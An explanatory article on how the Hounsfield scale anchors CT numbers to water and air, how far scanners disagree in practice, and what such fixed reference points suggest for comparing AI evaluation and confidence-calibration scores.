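# Hounsfield-style fixed reference points for AI confidence and evaluation scores

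## How the Hounsfield scale fixes its zero and its unit

The Hounsfield scale is the numerical scale of X-ray computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body from many X-ray measurements. It gives water the value 0 and air the value −1000, and it places every other material by how strongly it weakens X-rays compared with those two. A radiologist can therefore read a number off a scan from another hospital and know roughly what sort of tissue it stands for. Water and air are the scale's reference points, or anchors, whose values people have fixed by agreement so that they can measure everything else against them.

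People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems also publish many numbers, such as how confident a model is in an answer, how many test problems it solves, and how often it produces something harmful. Numbers from different laboratories are often hard to compare, for reasons similar to those that make raw readings from different X-ray machines hard to compare. Several groups have tied AI scores to a fixed reference, such as human working time or the score of a particular model. Judging whether those references can work for AI as water and air do for CT requires knowing exactly what water and air do, which takes a little physics and algebra to explain.

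### What a CT scanner measures

In an ordinary X-ray picture, everything along the path of the beam lands on the same spot of film. The engineer Godfrey Hounsfield described three limitations of this method in his Nobel lecture, *Computed Medical Imaging* (1979): structures at different depths overlap, soft tissues such as the liver and the pancreas look alike, and nobody can recover the density of a single substance from the average. A CT scanner sends X-rays through one thin slice of the body from hundreds of angles and records how much of each beam comes out on the far side. Every small block of tissue weakens the beam, so its total loss is the sum of many unknown losses. With enough crossing beams, a computer can solve for the loss in each block. The first commercial scanner, from the British company EMI, took 28,800 readings to produce a picture of 80 by 80 blocks, according to *How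 CT happened* (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021).

The number that comes out for each block is its linear attenuation coefficient, written μ. For X-rays of a single energy, the intensity that survives a thickness x of material is

I(x) = I₀ e^(−μx)

where I₀ is the intensity going in. A coefficient of 0.190 per centimeter, which is about right for water, means that one centimeter lets through 83 percent of the beam and ten centimeters only 15 percent.

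μ depends on the energy of the X-rays as well as on the tissue. In *Preliminary X-ray CT investigation to link Hounsfield unit measurements*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Levine, Peskin and colleagues (2018) point out that commercial machines use tubes with a broad spread of energies, and that the spread changes whenever an operator changes the tube voltage. Detectors also add errors. Those in the first EMI scanner drifted in gain (a stretch of all the readings) and in offset (a shift of all the readings), and the machine had to correct for this 180 times during one scan. The same piece of liver can therefore have different raw coefficients on two scanners, or on one scanner at two settings.

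### The formula and what it assumes

The Hounsfield unit (HU) deals with this by comparing each reading with the same machine's readings of water and air:

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air)

The formula gives 0 when μ = μ_water and −1000 when μ = μ_air, so one Hounsfield unit is one thousandth of the difference in attenuation between water and air. Air weakens X-rays so little that textbooks often set its coefficient to zero, which shortens the formula to 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / μ_water.

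Suppose scanner A reads water as 0.190 and some tissue as 0.1995, while scanner B reads water as 0.200 and the same tissue as 0.210. The raw figures for the tissue differ by about 5 percent. In Hounsfield units, scanner A gives 1000 × 0.0095 / 0.190 = 50, and scanner B gives 1000 × 0.010 / 0.200 = 50. The scanners now agree because scanner B's readings are scanner A's multiplied by a constant.

The full formula needs the air reading to correct for a constant shift between scanners. If scanner C reads everything 0.010 higher than scanner A, it gives 0.010 for air, 0.200 for water and 0.2095 for the tissue. The full formula still gives 1000 × 0.0095 / 0.190 = 50, but the short form gives 47.5 because it assumes that air reads zero.

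If one machine reads m where another reads s·m + t, the shift t drops out of both differences in the formula and the stretch s cancels between top and bottom. The scale therefore relies on the assumption that machines differ only by a shift and a stretch. Soft tissue comes close to satisfying this assumption because it is largely water. Between X-ray energies of 80 and 150 kiloelectronvolts, the coefficient of muscle falls from 0.1892 to 0.1550 per centimeter and that of water from 0.1835 to 0.1504, yet muscle comes out at about 31 HU at both energies. Bone and metal behave differently enough from water that scanners can still disagree about them. Levine and colleagues call the definition "somewhat incomplete" because it does not state the X-ray energy at which μ is to be taken. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, describes the scale as relative, not absolute. The scale still seems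 good enough for everyday diagnosis, and *Quantitative X-ray phase contrast computed tomography with grating interferometry* reports that clinical systems agree well enough for reliable diagnosis.

The same work also applies the formula to a different physical quantity, which describes how a material bends X-rays, by substituting that quantity for μ and keeping water and air as the anchors. The algebra is therefore not specific to attenuation, but anyone applying it to a new case has to show that the assumption holds there.

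### Why water and air

Hounsfield developed the scanner at EMI, and a London hospital scanned the first living patient on October 1, 1971. The patient's head went into a rubber sock inside a plastic box, and water filled the space between. Schulz and colleagues explain that this water bag evened out the range of signals reaching the detectors and provided a reference for the accuracy of the numbers. Water is the zero point of the Hounsfield scale, so every scan included a reference for zero.

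The EMI scale originally ran from −500 for air to about +500 for dense bone. The industry later doubled the numbers, which halved the size of the unit and put air at −1000, and the unit took Hounsfield's name. *A quantitative theory of the Hounsfield unit* (1977) proposed a standard definition and noted that any CT number converts to the scale after a simple calibration on air and water.

Hounsfield said he put zero at water for convenience, "as the absorption of water is close to that of tissue". Water and air are also good reference points because every hospital in the world can get them and neither changes from one decade to the next. For further precision, the definition specifies distilled water at standard temperature and pressure.

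### Two free choices

Water and air are two substances, and the number two matters. A scale that is linear in some underlying quantity has the form a·μ + b. The constant b settles where zero falls and the constant a settles how large one unit is, and nothing in nature dictates either. One reference point gives one equation, which cannot determine two unknowns. If scanners A and B agreed only to call water zero, and reported plain differences from it, the tissue in the example would come out at 0.0095 on one and 0.010 on the other. With a second reference point there are two equations:

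a·μ_water + b = 0

a·μ_air + b = −1000

Subtracting the equation for air from the equation for water gives a = 1000 / (μ_water − μ_air), and then b = −a·μ_water. Together these give the Hounsfield formula and fix the scale completely. A third material isn't needed to define the scale, but one with a known value could test whether the machines differ only by a shift and a stretch. Hospitals use phantoms, which are test objects made of known materials, for checks of this kind.

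The drawback of using only two reference points is that every other value depends on them. *Quality control of CT systems by automated monitoring of key performance indicators* calls water and air "two calibration points that affect the CT number of all other materials". If impurities made scanner A's calibration water absorb X-rays 1 percent too strongly, the tissue at 50 HU would drop to about 40, and the values for all other soft tissues would drop too.

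On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. In degrees Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero. On the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 283 and 293, so the warmer temperature is about 3.5 percent higher. Hounsfield units form an interval scale, so a tissue at 100 HU does not absorb twice as much as a tissue at 50 HU. Hounsfield explained in his lecture that adding 1000 recovers true absorption, with air at zero and water at 1000. The two tissues are then at 1100 and 1050, less than 5 percent apart. A ratio scale needs only one reference point, to set its unit, because its zero is already fixed.

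Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sorts AI measurements by scale type. Training time and energy use have a true zero, so they sit on ratio scales. A leaderboard position is only ordinal, since it shows which model is ahead but not by how much. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score from a statistical model of test answers, with an arbitrary zero. It is often unclear which type of scale a published AI score uses, and the type affects what one can conclude from the score. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, observe that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm.

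### Calibration, reproducibility and validity

"Calibration" has two meanings that are easily confused, especially in AI. Instrument calibration means adjusting a measuring device so that it reads the agreed values at its reference points, as when a technician scans water and sets the result to zero. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines it as relating an instrument's output to reference standards, and adds traceability, which is an unbroken chain of such calibrations, each with its own uncertainty, leading back to a recognized standard.

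Probability calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers prove right. If a model attaches 70 percent confidence to each of a thousand answers, about seven hundred of them should be correct. MIT's *Method prevents an AI model from being overconfident about wrong answers* uses calibration in this sense for language models. The standard of comparison is a record of outcomes rather than a physical substance like the water that sets zero on the Hounsfield scale, and that record exists only for questions that somebody has already settled.

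Neither sort of calibration guarantees that a number means what its users think it means. A reading is reproducible if it comes out the same on another day or in another laboratory. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines validity as how well a tool "actually measures what it claims to measure". Hounsfield encountered the difference early. His first picture of a human brain, a preserved museum specimen, showed gray and white matter clearly, but further analysis showed that the formalin preservative had exaggerated the readings. Repeating the scan would have produced the same exaggerated readings. He found the size of the error by switching to fresh bullocks' brains, in which the contrast was weaker but still visible.

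Anchors help with reproducibility much more than with validity. Levine and colleagues write that the first question in metrology, the science of measurement, is "What is the measurand?", or what is being measured. Hounsfield units measure only X-ray attenuation relative to water. Two substances that attenuate X-rays equally get the same number whatever they are made of, so a foreign body can be hard to see in tissue of similar density.

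### Measurement in AI evaluation

In AI evaluation, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. The test setup consists of the prompts, the tools the model may use, the time and computing budget, and the grader. A reference model is one whose score testers fix or use as the standard for scoring other models. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes baselines in general as reference points for comparing systems.

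Like a raw attenuation coefficient, a raw benchmark score depends on both the thing being tested and the apparatus. The resemblance is limited, because changing the test setup may help one model a great deal and another hardly at all, and shifting and stretching the scale can't correct for that. Comparisons with people have a similar weakness. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on which humans happened to take it.

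Complaints about this have become common. Perrier calls AI evaluation "a sort of wild-west" of practices without a common measure, and wants a formal theory that states the scale type of each quantity and the transformations it allows. Song and colleagues, reporting the priorities of a 2025 conference on AI safety research in Singapore, find that current risk assessments generally lack standardization, repeatability and precision, and expect better metrology to reduce the need for large safety margins. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent rely on simple pass-or-fail proportions, often without stating uncertainty. They recommend borrowing traceable calibration from the older measuring sciences.

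Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, and that many lack a relevant human or other non-AI baseline. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A later NIST draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) summarizes, gives organizations a method for building their own assessments in place of one-size-fits-all tests. This may suit a company choosing a product, but it does little to make different companies' numbers comparable.

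No AI scale in use is equivalent to the Hounsfield scale. Some have two reference points, such as game scores that run from random play to human play and an index anchored to two particular models, but none of these points are as well established as water and air are in CT. Comparing these scales with CT is a way to examine them, not a method that AI evaluators follow.

### Five questions for any reference point

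The CT case suggests what to ask of each scale in turn.

1. What fixes the zero and the unit? In CT, water fixes the zero, and the gap between water and air fixes the unit.

2. Can others reproduce the reference? A hospital anywhere can obtain distilled water without asking permission of whoever invented the scale.

3. Does it stay the same? A drifting reference is worse than an obviously broken one, since every value on the scale drifts with it and nothing looks amiss.

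4. Does it respond to changed conditions as the measured things do? Metrologists call this property commutability. Water has it for muscle, whose attenuation falls in step with that of water as the X-ray energy rises, and has it much less for bone.

5. Does it lie near the values that matter? StatPearls puts cerebrospinal fluid at +15 HU, white matter at +25 and gray matter at +40, all very close to water. An error of 1 percent in the size of the unit moves gray matter by less than half a Hounsfield unit, while it moves dense bone at 1000 HU by 10.

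## How well CT scanners agree in practice

The Hounsfield formula removes any difference between scanners that amounts to a shift and a stretch of their readings. Physicists measure the remaining disagreement by scanning the same test object, called a phantom, on many machines. Phantoms are better suited to this than patients because the manufacturer specifies their contents and repeated doses of X-rays don't harm them.

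### Thirty-six scanners and five materials

Cropp, Seslija and colleagues (2013), in *Scanner and kVp dependence of measured CT numbers*, reported on 36 scanners looked after by one physics group in Vancouver: 25 from GE, ten from Siemens and one from Toshiba. The group scanned the American College of Radiology (ACR) accreditation phantom, which has inserts of air, polyethylene, acrylic, imitation bone, and solid water, a plastic that imitates water. They kept the scan settings as similar as the machines allowed and repeated the scan at every tube voltage each machine offered. The tube voltage, in kilovolts (kV), sets the highest photon energy in the beam.

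The group excluded one GE scanner because it failed its water test. They treated three Siemens machines separately because they are combined with nuclear medicine cameras and use different voltages. The median readings for the remaining 24 GE and seven Siemens scanners, in Hounsfield units, were as follows.

| Material | GE, 80 kV | GE, 120 kV | GE, 140 kV | Siemens, 80 kV | Siemens, 120 kV | Siemens, 140 kV |
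|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid water | 3.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Air | −973 | −977 | −977 | −995 | −996 | −998 |
| Polyethylene | −124 | −92 | −84 | −122 | −93 | −86 |
| Acrylic | 98 | 123 | 129 | 111 | 132 | 137 |
| Imitation bone | 1326 | 988 | 907 | 1192 | 880 | 821 |

At 120 kV the two makers' medians are about 5 HU apart for solid water and 1 HU apart for polyethylene, but 108 HU apart for bone. Changing the voltage has a larger effect. On GE scanners, bone falls by 419 HU between 80 and 140 kV, while polyethylene and acrylic rise. The single Toshiba scanner gave 902 to 949 HU for bone across its voltages, with no clear trend, which suggests that a maker's image processing can offset much of the effect of voltage.

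Scanners from the same maker agree much better. At 120 kV, the middle half of readings for bone falls within 20 HU on GE scanners and within 16 HU on Siemens scanners. Levine and colleagues, who compared these data with a physical model, distinguish precision (a measurement repeats under given conditions) from accuracy (it is right by some outside definition). They consider CT already precise but not yet accurate. They do not say that either maker is wrong, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the definition of the Hounsfield unit does not specify the X-ray energy.

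A later study found a smaller gap between makers for bone but a larger one for water. *Evaluating the use of diagnostic CT with flattening filter free beams* (Van de Kleut, Buckley and Ali, 2025) compared scans of one phantom at 120 kV on Toshiba, GE and Philips machines. The readings differed by 10 HU for water and by 50 HU for the densest bone insert. On the Philips machine, raising the voltage from 100 to 140 kV changed the reading for water by 4 HU and lowered the reading for dense bone by 306 HU, from 1387 to 1081.

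The GE machine gave the lowest readings of the three for both water and dense bone, whereas in Vancouver the GE scanners gave higher readings than the Siemens and Toshiba scanners for both materials. The two comparisons used different scanner models, phantoms and imitation bones, so their results don't contradict each other. But they make it unlikely that a hospital could correct for a scanner's maker by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

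CT scanners can give wrong values even for air. *CT image quality over time* (Roa, Andersen and Martinsen, 2015) followed six scanners from four makers at one hospital in Oslo for up to six years. All six passed the usual linearity test, which requires a squared correlation of at least 0.98 between the readings and the materials' attenuation coefficients. Yet a GE and a Toshiba scanner differed by roughly 65 to 72 HU on air and 69 to 77 HU on Teflon. The Toshiba scanner gave higher values than the others for materials above zero and lower values for materials below it, as a more stretched scale would. Stretching the scale doesn't change the correlation, so the scanners could pass the test and still disagree. Different phantoms may account for some of the gap on Teflon, but probably not for the gap on air.

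### Why the readings depend on X-ray energy

*Understanding Photon-Counting CT* (Perera Molligoda Arachchige and Darvizeh, 2026) describes the two processes that account for most of the attenuation in a CT scan. In photoelectric absorption, an atom absorbs a photon completely, with a probability that varies roughly as Z³/E³, where Z is the atomic number and E is the photon energy. In Compton scattering, a photon loses some of its energy to an electron and changes direction, with a probability that depends mainly on electron density.

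Under the Z³/E³ rule, doubling the photon energy cuts photoelectric absorption to an eighth. Compton scattering changes much less. As the energy rises, attenuation therefore falls more in materials where photoelectric absorption accounts for much of it. Bone is one of these materials because it contains calcium (atomic number 20). By the same rule, photoelectric absorption is about 16 times as high in calcium as in oxygen (atomic number 8), the heavier element in water.

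If air's attenuation is treated as zero, a reading of 1326 HU means that bone attenuates the beam 2.33 times as strongly as water, and a reading of 907 HU means 1.91 times. Bone and water both attenuate less at 140 kV than at 80 kV, but bone loses more, so the ratio falls. Polyethylene contains only carbon and hydrogen, which are lighter than oxygen, so it starts with less photoelectric absorption than water and loses less. Its ratio to water therefore rises.

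The formula sets water to 0 and air to −1000 at every voltage. A linear scale can fix only two points, so the readings for other materials, such as bone and polyethylene, can still change with voltage. A different pair of anchors would not solve the problem, because as voltage increases, bone readings fall and polyethylene readings rise.

The voltage only partly describes the beam. Roa and colleagues take the average photon energy at 120 kV to be about 60 kiloelectronvolts (keV) after filtering, but metal filters, scanner design and patient size all change the mixture of photon energies. Dense tissue also removes low-energy photons first, so the beam's average energy rises as it passes through, an effect called beam hardening. Makers correct for this differently. Cropp and colleagues mention filtering and these corrections as possible reasons for the gap between GE and Siemens, though they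 did not set out to explain it. Levine told Dworetzky (2019), a trade reporter, that different makers' machines had long disagreed because nobody had given the engineers a rule for handling the mixture of energies.

Soft tissue readings also depend somewhat on tube voltage. Muscle keeps nearly the same value between photon energies of 80 and 150 keV, but most photons in a hospital beam have less energy than that, and photoelectric absorption matters more at lower energies. *Artificial intelligence-driven assessment of sarcopenia in orthopedic geriatrics*, a review of ways to measure muscle loss, reports that lower tube voltages raise the measured density of muscle by 14 to 40 percent, which would be 7 to 20 HU for muscle at 50 HU.

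### Telling materials apart with two energies

Quite different materials can share a Hounsfield value because the value combines two processes. A heavier element at low density can attenuate a beam as much as a lighter element at high density. For example, iodine, which radiologists inject to make blood vessels visible, can look the same as calcium in the vessel wall.

A second scan at another voltage can distinguish iodine contrast from calcified bone when both have the same HU value on the first. *Advances for Pulmonary Functional Imaging* gives typical values for iodine contrast of 600 HU at 80 kV and 300 HU at 140 kV, a ratio of 2. For calcified bone it gives 800 and 533 HU, a ratio of 1.5. If the iodine were more concentrated and also measured 800 HU at 80 kV, a single scan at that voltage could not distinguish it from the bone. At 140 kV, the iodine would measure about 400 HU and the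 bone 533.

Dual-energy CT applies this idea to every point in the picture. The attenuation of a material can be written as

μ(E) = a_p · p(E) + a_c · c(E)

where p(E) and c(E) are the known ways in which photoelectric absorption and Compton scattering change with energy, and a_p and a_c say how much of each the material contributes. A scan at one energy gives one equation with two unknowns. A scan at a second energy gives another equation, and a computer can then solve for both. Hounsfield had the idea himself. *Dual-energy CT in Cardiothoracic Imaging* quotes his suggestion from 1973 of taking two pictures of the same slice, at 100 and 140 kV, to bring out areas of high atomic number.

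Levine and colleagues tested whether a third voltage adds information by scanning 30 powders, a bottle of water and a bottle of air on a Siemens scanner at four voltages. The samples covered 13 elements up to calcium. Two numbers per material accounted for the readings at all four voltages, to within the noise. Two materials that share both numbers give the same readings at any of these voltages, which is how a plastic can imitate water. Heavier elements such as iodine would probably need at least one more measurement, because their absorption jumps at an energy within the range that hospitals use.

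With data from two energies, software can also calculate the image that photons of one chosen energy would have produced. Leng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of acquisition and reconstruction parameters on quantitative accuracy*, tested such images on a Philips scanner whose detector has two layers, one for low-energy and one for high-energy photons. They varied the voltage, the dose and several other settings, one at a time. Ordinary CT readings changed by as much as 118 HU, while readings calculated for 70 keV changed by no more than 8 HU. Readings calculated for 40 keV changed by up to 27 HU, so the choice of energy matters. Naming a single energy fills a gap in the definition of the Hounsfield unit, which doesn't specify one. Because the test used only one scanner, it can't show whether another maker's software would produce the same values.

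### Water and its plastic substitute

Water is inconvenient to build into a phantom that has to travel between hospitals, so many phantoms contain solid water instead. Solid water can replace water only if it is commutable, meaning that it responds to a change of scanner or settings as water does.

The Vancouver physicists first measured solid water, a plastic substitute for water. If the reading was too far from zero, they scanned the manufacturer's own phantom, which contains real water. Most of the GE scanners read between 5 and 7 HU on solid water at one or more voltages, but all of those scanners read within 3 HU of zero on real water, as GE requires. The only scanner that failed on real water had read 10 to 13 HU on the plastic. The group originally rescanned whenever solid water read more than 4 HU from zero, but this caused so many unnecessary checks that they widened the limit to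 5 HU, and later to 7 HU on the high side for GE scanners.

*Evaluation of commercial extension plates for the ACR CT accreditation phantom* (Greene-Donnelly and Ogden, 2016) tested nine scanners from four makers. All nine passed their makers' water tests. But two GE scanners of the same model, at different sites, read 9.05 and 8.5 HU on solid water during an abdominal scan with the widest beam, above the ACR's limit of 7 HU. With plates added to extend the phantom, the readings dropped to 4.35 and 4.1 HU. Both scanners passed in a head scan without the plates.

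The density of the plastic does not seem to explain the differences between scanners. Levine and colleagues found that their model would fit the solid water readings better if the plastic were 1 percent denser than its maker states, which would raise its value by about 10 HU. But the value would then rise on every scanner, and the Siemens scanners in Vancouver read close to zero. The two phantoms used there also agreed to within 1.9 HU on solid water. The plates are better evidence, because they changed the reading without changing the plastic. Earlier work had suggested that scattered X-rays from wide beams were a cause. If so, a reference material's value depends on its surroundings and how it is scanned, as well as on what it is made of.

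A patient's body size can also affect CT readings. AuntMinnie's news report *CT coronary calcium results vary by scanner, body type* (2005) describes a heart study in which a phantom with the same calcium rods lay beneath every participant during the scan. The phantom's average reading was 120.1 HU under people of normal weight or less and 108.9 HU under the most obese group. Beam hardening in the larger bodies may explain the drop. A scanner that measures water correctly in the morning check can therefore still give different values for the same calcium in two patients.

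### Small errors at a decision threshold

A difference of 10 HU is hard to see in an image, but it matters when a doctor compares the number with a fixed limit. Coronary calcium scoring, which estimates a person's risk of heart disease from calcium in the arteries of the heart, uses several such limits. The standard method, the Agatston score, ignores anything below 130 HU and weights each deposit by its peak value: 1 for 130 to 199 HU, 2 for 200 to 299, 3 for 300 to 399, and 4 for 400 and above. A deposit that peaks at 195 HU on one scanner and 205 HU on another gets twice the weight on the second.

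*Measuring coronary calcium on CT images adjusted for attenuation differences* (Nelson, Kronmal, Carr and colleagues, 2005), the heart study that AuntMinnie reported, used scans from two large American trials. Each participant was scanned lying on a phantom that held four rods with known amounts of calcium. The phantom's average reading was 110 HU on Siemens scanners, 116 on electron-beam scanners and 121.5 on GE LightSpeed scanners. Different voltages explained part of this variation, but readings from the electron-beam scanners still differed by 9.1 HU even though all of them ran at 130 kV. The researchers used the rods to adjust each person's scan to a common level and then recalculated the calcium scores.

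The average score fell by 8 points, but individual changes ranged from a drop of 650 to a rise of 1,071. According to Cropp and colleagues, who cite the result, 336 of 9,553 people (3.5 percent) moved to a different clinical category. The result does not show that the new categories predicted heart disease better, and Nelson's group said that data on later illness and death were still needed. They also warned that a phantom under the back might not respond as the arteries do.

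Scans done for other reasons often reveal a lump in an adrenal gland, above the kidney. According to *Hounsfield unit thresholds in differentiating adenoma from nonadenoma adrenal masses* (Özbaş, Etleç and colleagues, 2026), about 80 percent of these lumps are adenomas, which are benign, and the rest include cancers. Many adenomas contain a lot of fat, which lowers their attenuation, so doctors use a single cutoff to identify them. If a uniform mass measures 10 HU or less without contrast, it is probably an adenoma and the patient needs no further tests.

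A scanner that reads 5 HU too high would show a benign mass of 8 HU as 13, and the patient would need more tests. One that reads 5 HU too low would show a suspicious mass of 13 HU as a reassuring 8, which is the more dangerous mistake. Even a working scanner can be nearly this far off, since the usual regulatory limit for water is 4 HU either way. The evidence for the rule is also thinner than its precise number suggests. *Adrenal Incidentaloma* (2020) describes a meta-analysis in which only two studies, with a total of 102 such masses, met the strict criteria.

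Some rules avoid part of the problem by measuring a change in HU instead of relying on a single reading. Doctors suspect cancer when a kidney cyst's reading rises by more than 15 HU after an injection of contrast, and they usually consider a rise of less than 10 HU benign. If the same scanner takes both readings, any constant error cancels out. Voltage still affects the result, because the iodine in the contrast reads about twice as high at 80 kV as at 140 kV. Iodine that adds 8 HU at 140 kV would add roughly 16 HU at 80 kV, enough to move the cyst from benign to suspicious.

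In other uses, large disagreements do little harm, so how closely scanners need to agree depends on the decision being made. To test whether doctors could plan palliative radiotherapy from ordinary diagnostic scans, Van de Kleut and colleagues recalculated 30 treatment plans using the readings from each scanner and voltage. Some of those readings differed by 306 HU for dense bone, but the average dose changed by at most 0.3 percent.

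### Tolerances, recalibration and fixed protocols

Regulators mostly set limits for the reference points. Health Canada requires water to read within 4 HU of 0 and air within 10 HU of −1000. European guidelines set the same limit for water and allow readings for other materials to drift by up to 5 HU from the scanner's earlier ones. A scanner can meet all these limits and still differ from another maker's scanner by 100 HU on bone.

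The ACR sets a common range for bone of 850 to 970 HU at 120 to 130 kV, but the median GE scanner in Vancouver was above it at 988. Cropp and colleagues responded by setting separate ranges for each maker and voltage. At 120 kV, they accept 940 to 1000 HU for bone on a GE scanner and 860 to 900 on a Siemens scanner. These ranges do not overlap, so a reading that passes for one maker fails for the other. Separate ranges are a sensible way to detect changes in a machine, but they do not make GE and Siemens values comparable.

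Recalibration also has limits. Four of the Vancouver scanners gave odd readings for air inside the phantom, about −965 HU on two GE machines and −1020 HU on two Siemens machines. Recalibrating all four moved the readings by less than 5 HU. One of the Siemens machines also read bone at 1937 HU at 80 kV, hundreds of units above any other scanner. Recalibration changed that reading by less than 20 HU, but switching from a head scan to a body scan lowered it to 1207 HU. The fault seems to have been in how the machine computed head images, which correcting its zero and unit could not fix.

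Repeated checks are still worthwhile because readings can drift. Roa and colleagues saw changes over time on individual scanners and advised doctors to use Hounsfield values cautiously in diagnosis. Newer scanners can be quite steady. *Longitudinal CT number characterization of a novel upright CT* followed one scanner from December 2024 to July 2025, through software upgrades and recalibrations. For every material in its body-sized phantom, the standard deviation between sessions was 4.9 HU or less.

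Hospitals can also agree on settings. *Standardization of Preclinical PET/CT Imaging to Improve Quantitative Accuracy, Precision, and Reproducibility* compared laboratory scanners at four sites. With each site's default settings, the average reading for one dense rod ranged from 2,018 to 3,599 HU. A shared protocol brought the readings closer together. But a fixed protocol prevents staff from lowering the voltage for a child or raising it for a large adult.

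### More reference materials and a fuller definition

Another remedy is to add reference points close to the tissue of interest. Doctors assess emphysema, a disease that destroys lung tissue, by measuring how much of the lung falls below a certain Hounsfield value. Healthy lung is mostly air and lies far from water on the scale. In *Standardizing CT Lung Density Measure Across Scanner Manufacturers* (2017), Chen-Mayer, Fuld and colleagues used a phantom containing foams about as dense as lung. They calibrated these against reference foams from NIST and determined how each scanner's readings relate to the foam's electron density. With this correction and a simple physical model, scanners from four makers agreed to within 1 HU. This is closer agreement than any of the general limits require, but it was measured on foam, and a living lung also changes with each breath.

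Levine and colleagues, also at NIST, propose fixing the definition itself by connecting CT readings to the International System of Units. They would specify how much each chemical element adds to a reading per mole in a cubic meter. Anyone could then calculate what a given mixture should read in a specified beam, and makers could design their scanners to match. Their model has one adjustable number, the thickness of an imaginary aluminum filter, which they fitted to their own powder measurements. Without further adjustment, the model accounted for most published phantom readings from dozens of other scanners.

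The model is not yet accurate enough to settle the disagreement over bone. Its stated accuracy is 10 percent. For a material that attenuates twice as strongly as water, that is about 200 HU, more than the gap between GE and Siemens. Levine and colleagues call a fully traceable scale a long-term goal that may require manufacturers and standards bodies to work together. Levine was more hopeful when he spoke to Dworetzky, saying that manufacturers would need to change their existing practice only slightly.

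Photon-counting scanners make it easier to specify the energy. Their detectors register photons individually and sort them by energy, whereas ordinary detectors add up all the energy that reaches them. *Coronary artery calcium scoring* (2026) tested one on a chest phantom with nine calcium deposits. The researchers calculated images for a photon energy of 65 keV and adjusted the calcium thresholds to correspond to the same calcium density at that energy. Scores varied 78 percent less than with the standard method on a conventional scanner. Some of the gain came from thinner slices and newer image reconstruction, since the same scanner with those improvements alone did nearly as well.

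Photon-counting detectors add their own sources of disagreement. Two photons that arrive almost together can register as one, and a photon that lands near the edge of a detector element can split its signal with the neighboring one. Makers use different detector materials, energy ranges and corrections for these errors. Perera Molligoda Arachchige and Darvizeh list limited comparability between platforms among the weaknesses of photon-counting CT. *Impact of Different Energy Levels of Virtual Monoenergetic Reconstructions on Radiomic Features* (Vahidi Noghani, Rotkopf and colleagues, 2026) examines numerical descriptions of texture and shape, which can depend on much more than the average Hounsfield value. These descriptions could be stable when the scan and reconstruction stayed the same, but they were less interchangeable across energy levels or image types.

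## Model confidence: probabilities checked against outcomes

Hounsfield had to choose a zero and a unit for his scale. Probability already has both, since 0 means impossible and 1 means certain, whichever AI model produces the number. A model's calibration still has to be checked, that is, whether answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

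A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts measures of confidence into three families. Token confidence comes from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is a percentage that the model writes when asked. Consistency is agreement among repeated answers, so if a model gives the same answer in eight of ten attempts, its confidence is 0.8. Testers can use consistency even when a company does not publish token probabilities.

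Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer would penalize long answers, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. Another method, P(True), combines asking the model about its answer with measuring token probabilities. In the version that *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses, the tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of the token for "true".

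A model's token probabilities for the same answer can vary widely with the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations, and changed only the text before each answer when they read the probabilities. The average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked the model for its confidence. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the longer prompt.

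The longer prompt also changed how the answers ranked by token confidence. The chance that a right answer ranked above a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Shifting and stretching the scale cannot change the ranking, so it cannot convert one set of readings into the other. The prompt is therefore part of the measuring instrument, much as tube voltage is in CT.

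*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that models answering scientific questions mostly stated their confidence using a small set of high scores. In models trained to follow instructions, these scores did not correlate with how often the answers were right. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did slightly better.

### Reliability diagrams, calibration error and the Brier score

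Suppose a model answers 200 questions, half of them with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.6.

| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Both points for this model lie below the diagonal, so it is overconfident. Real confidence values vary more than these two, so testers usually sort them into ten bins, each 0.1 wide.

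Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10, so confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average.

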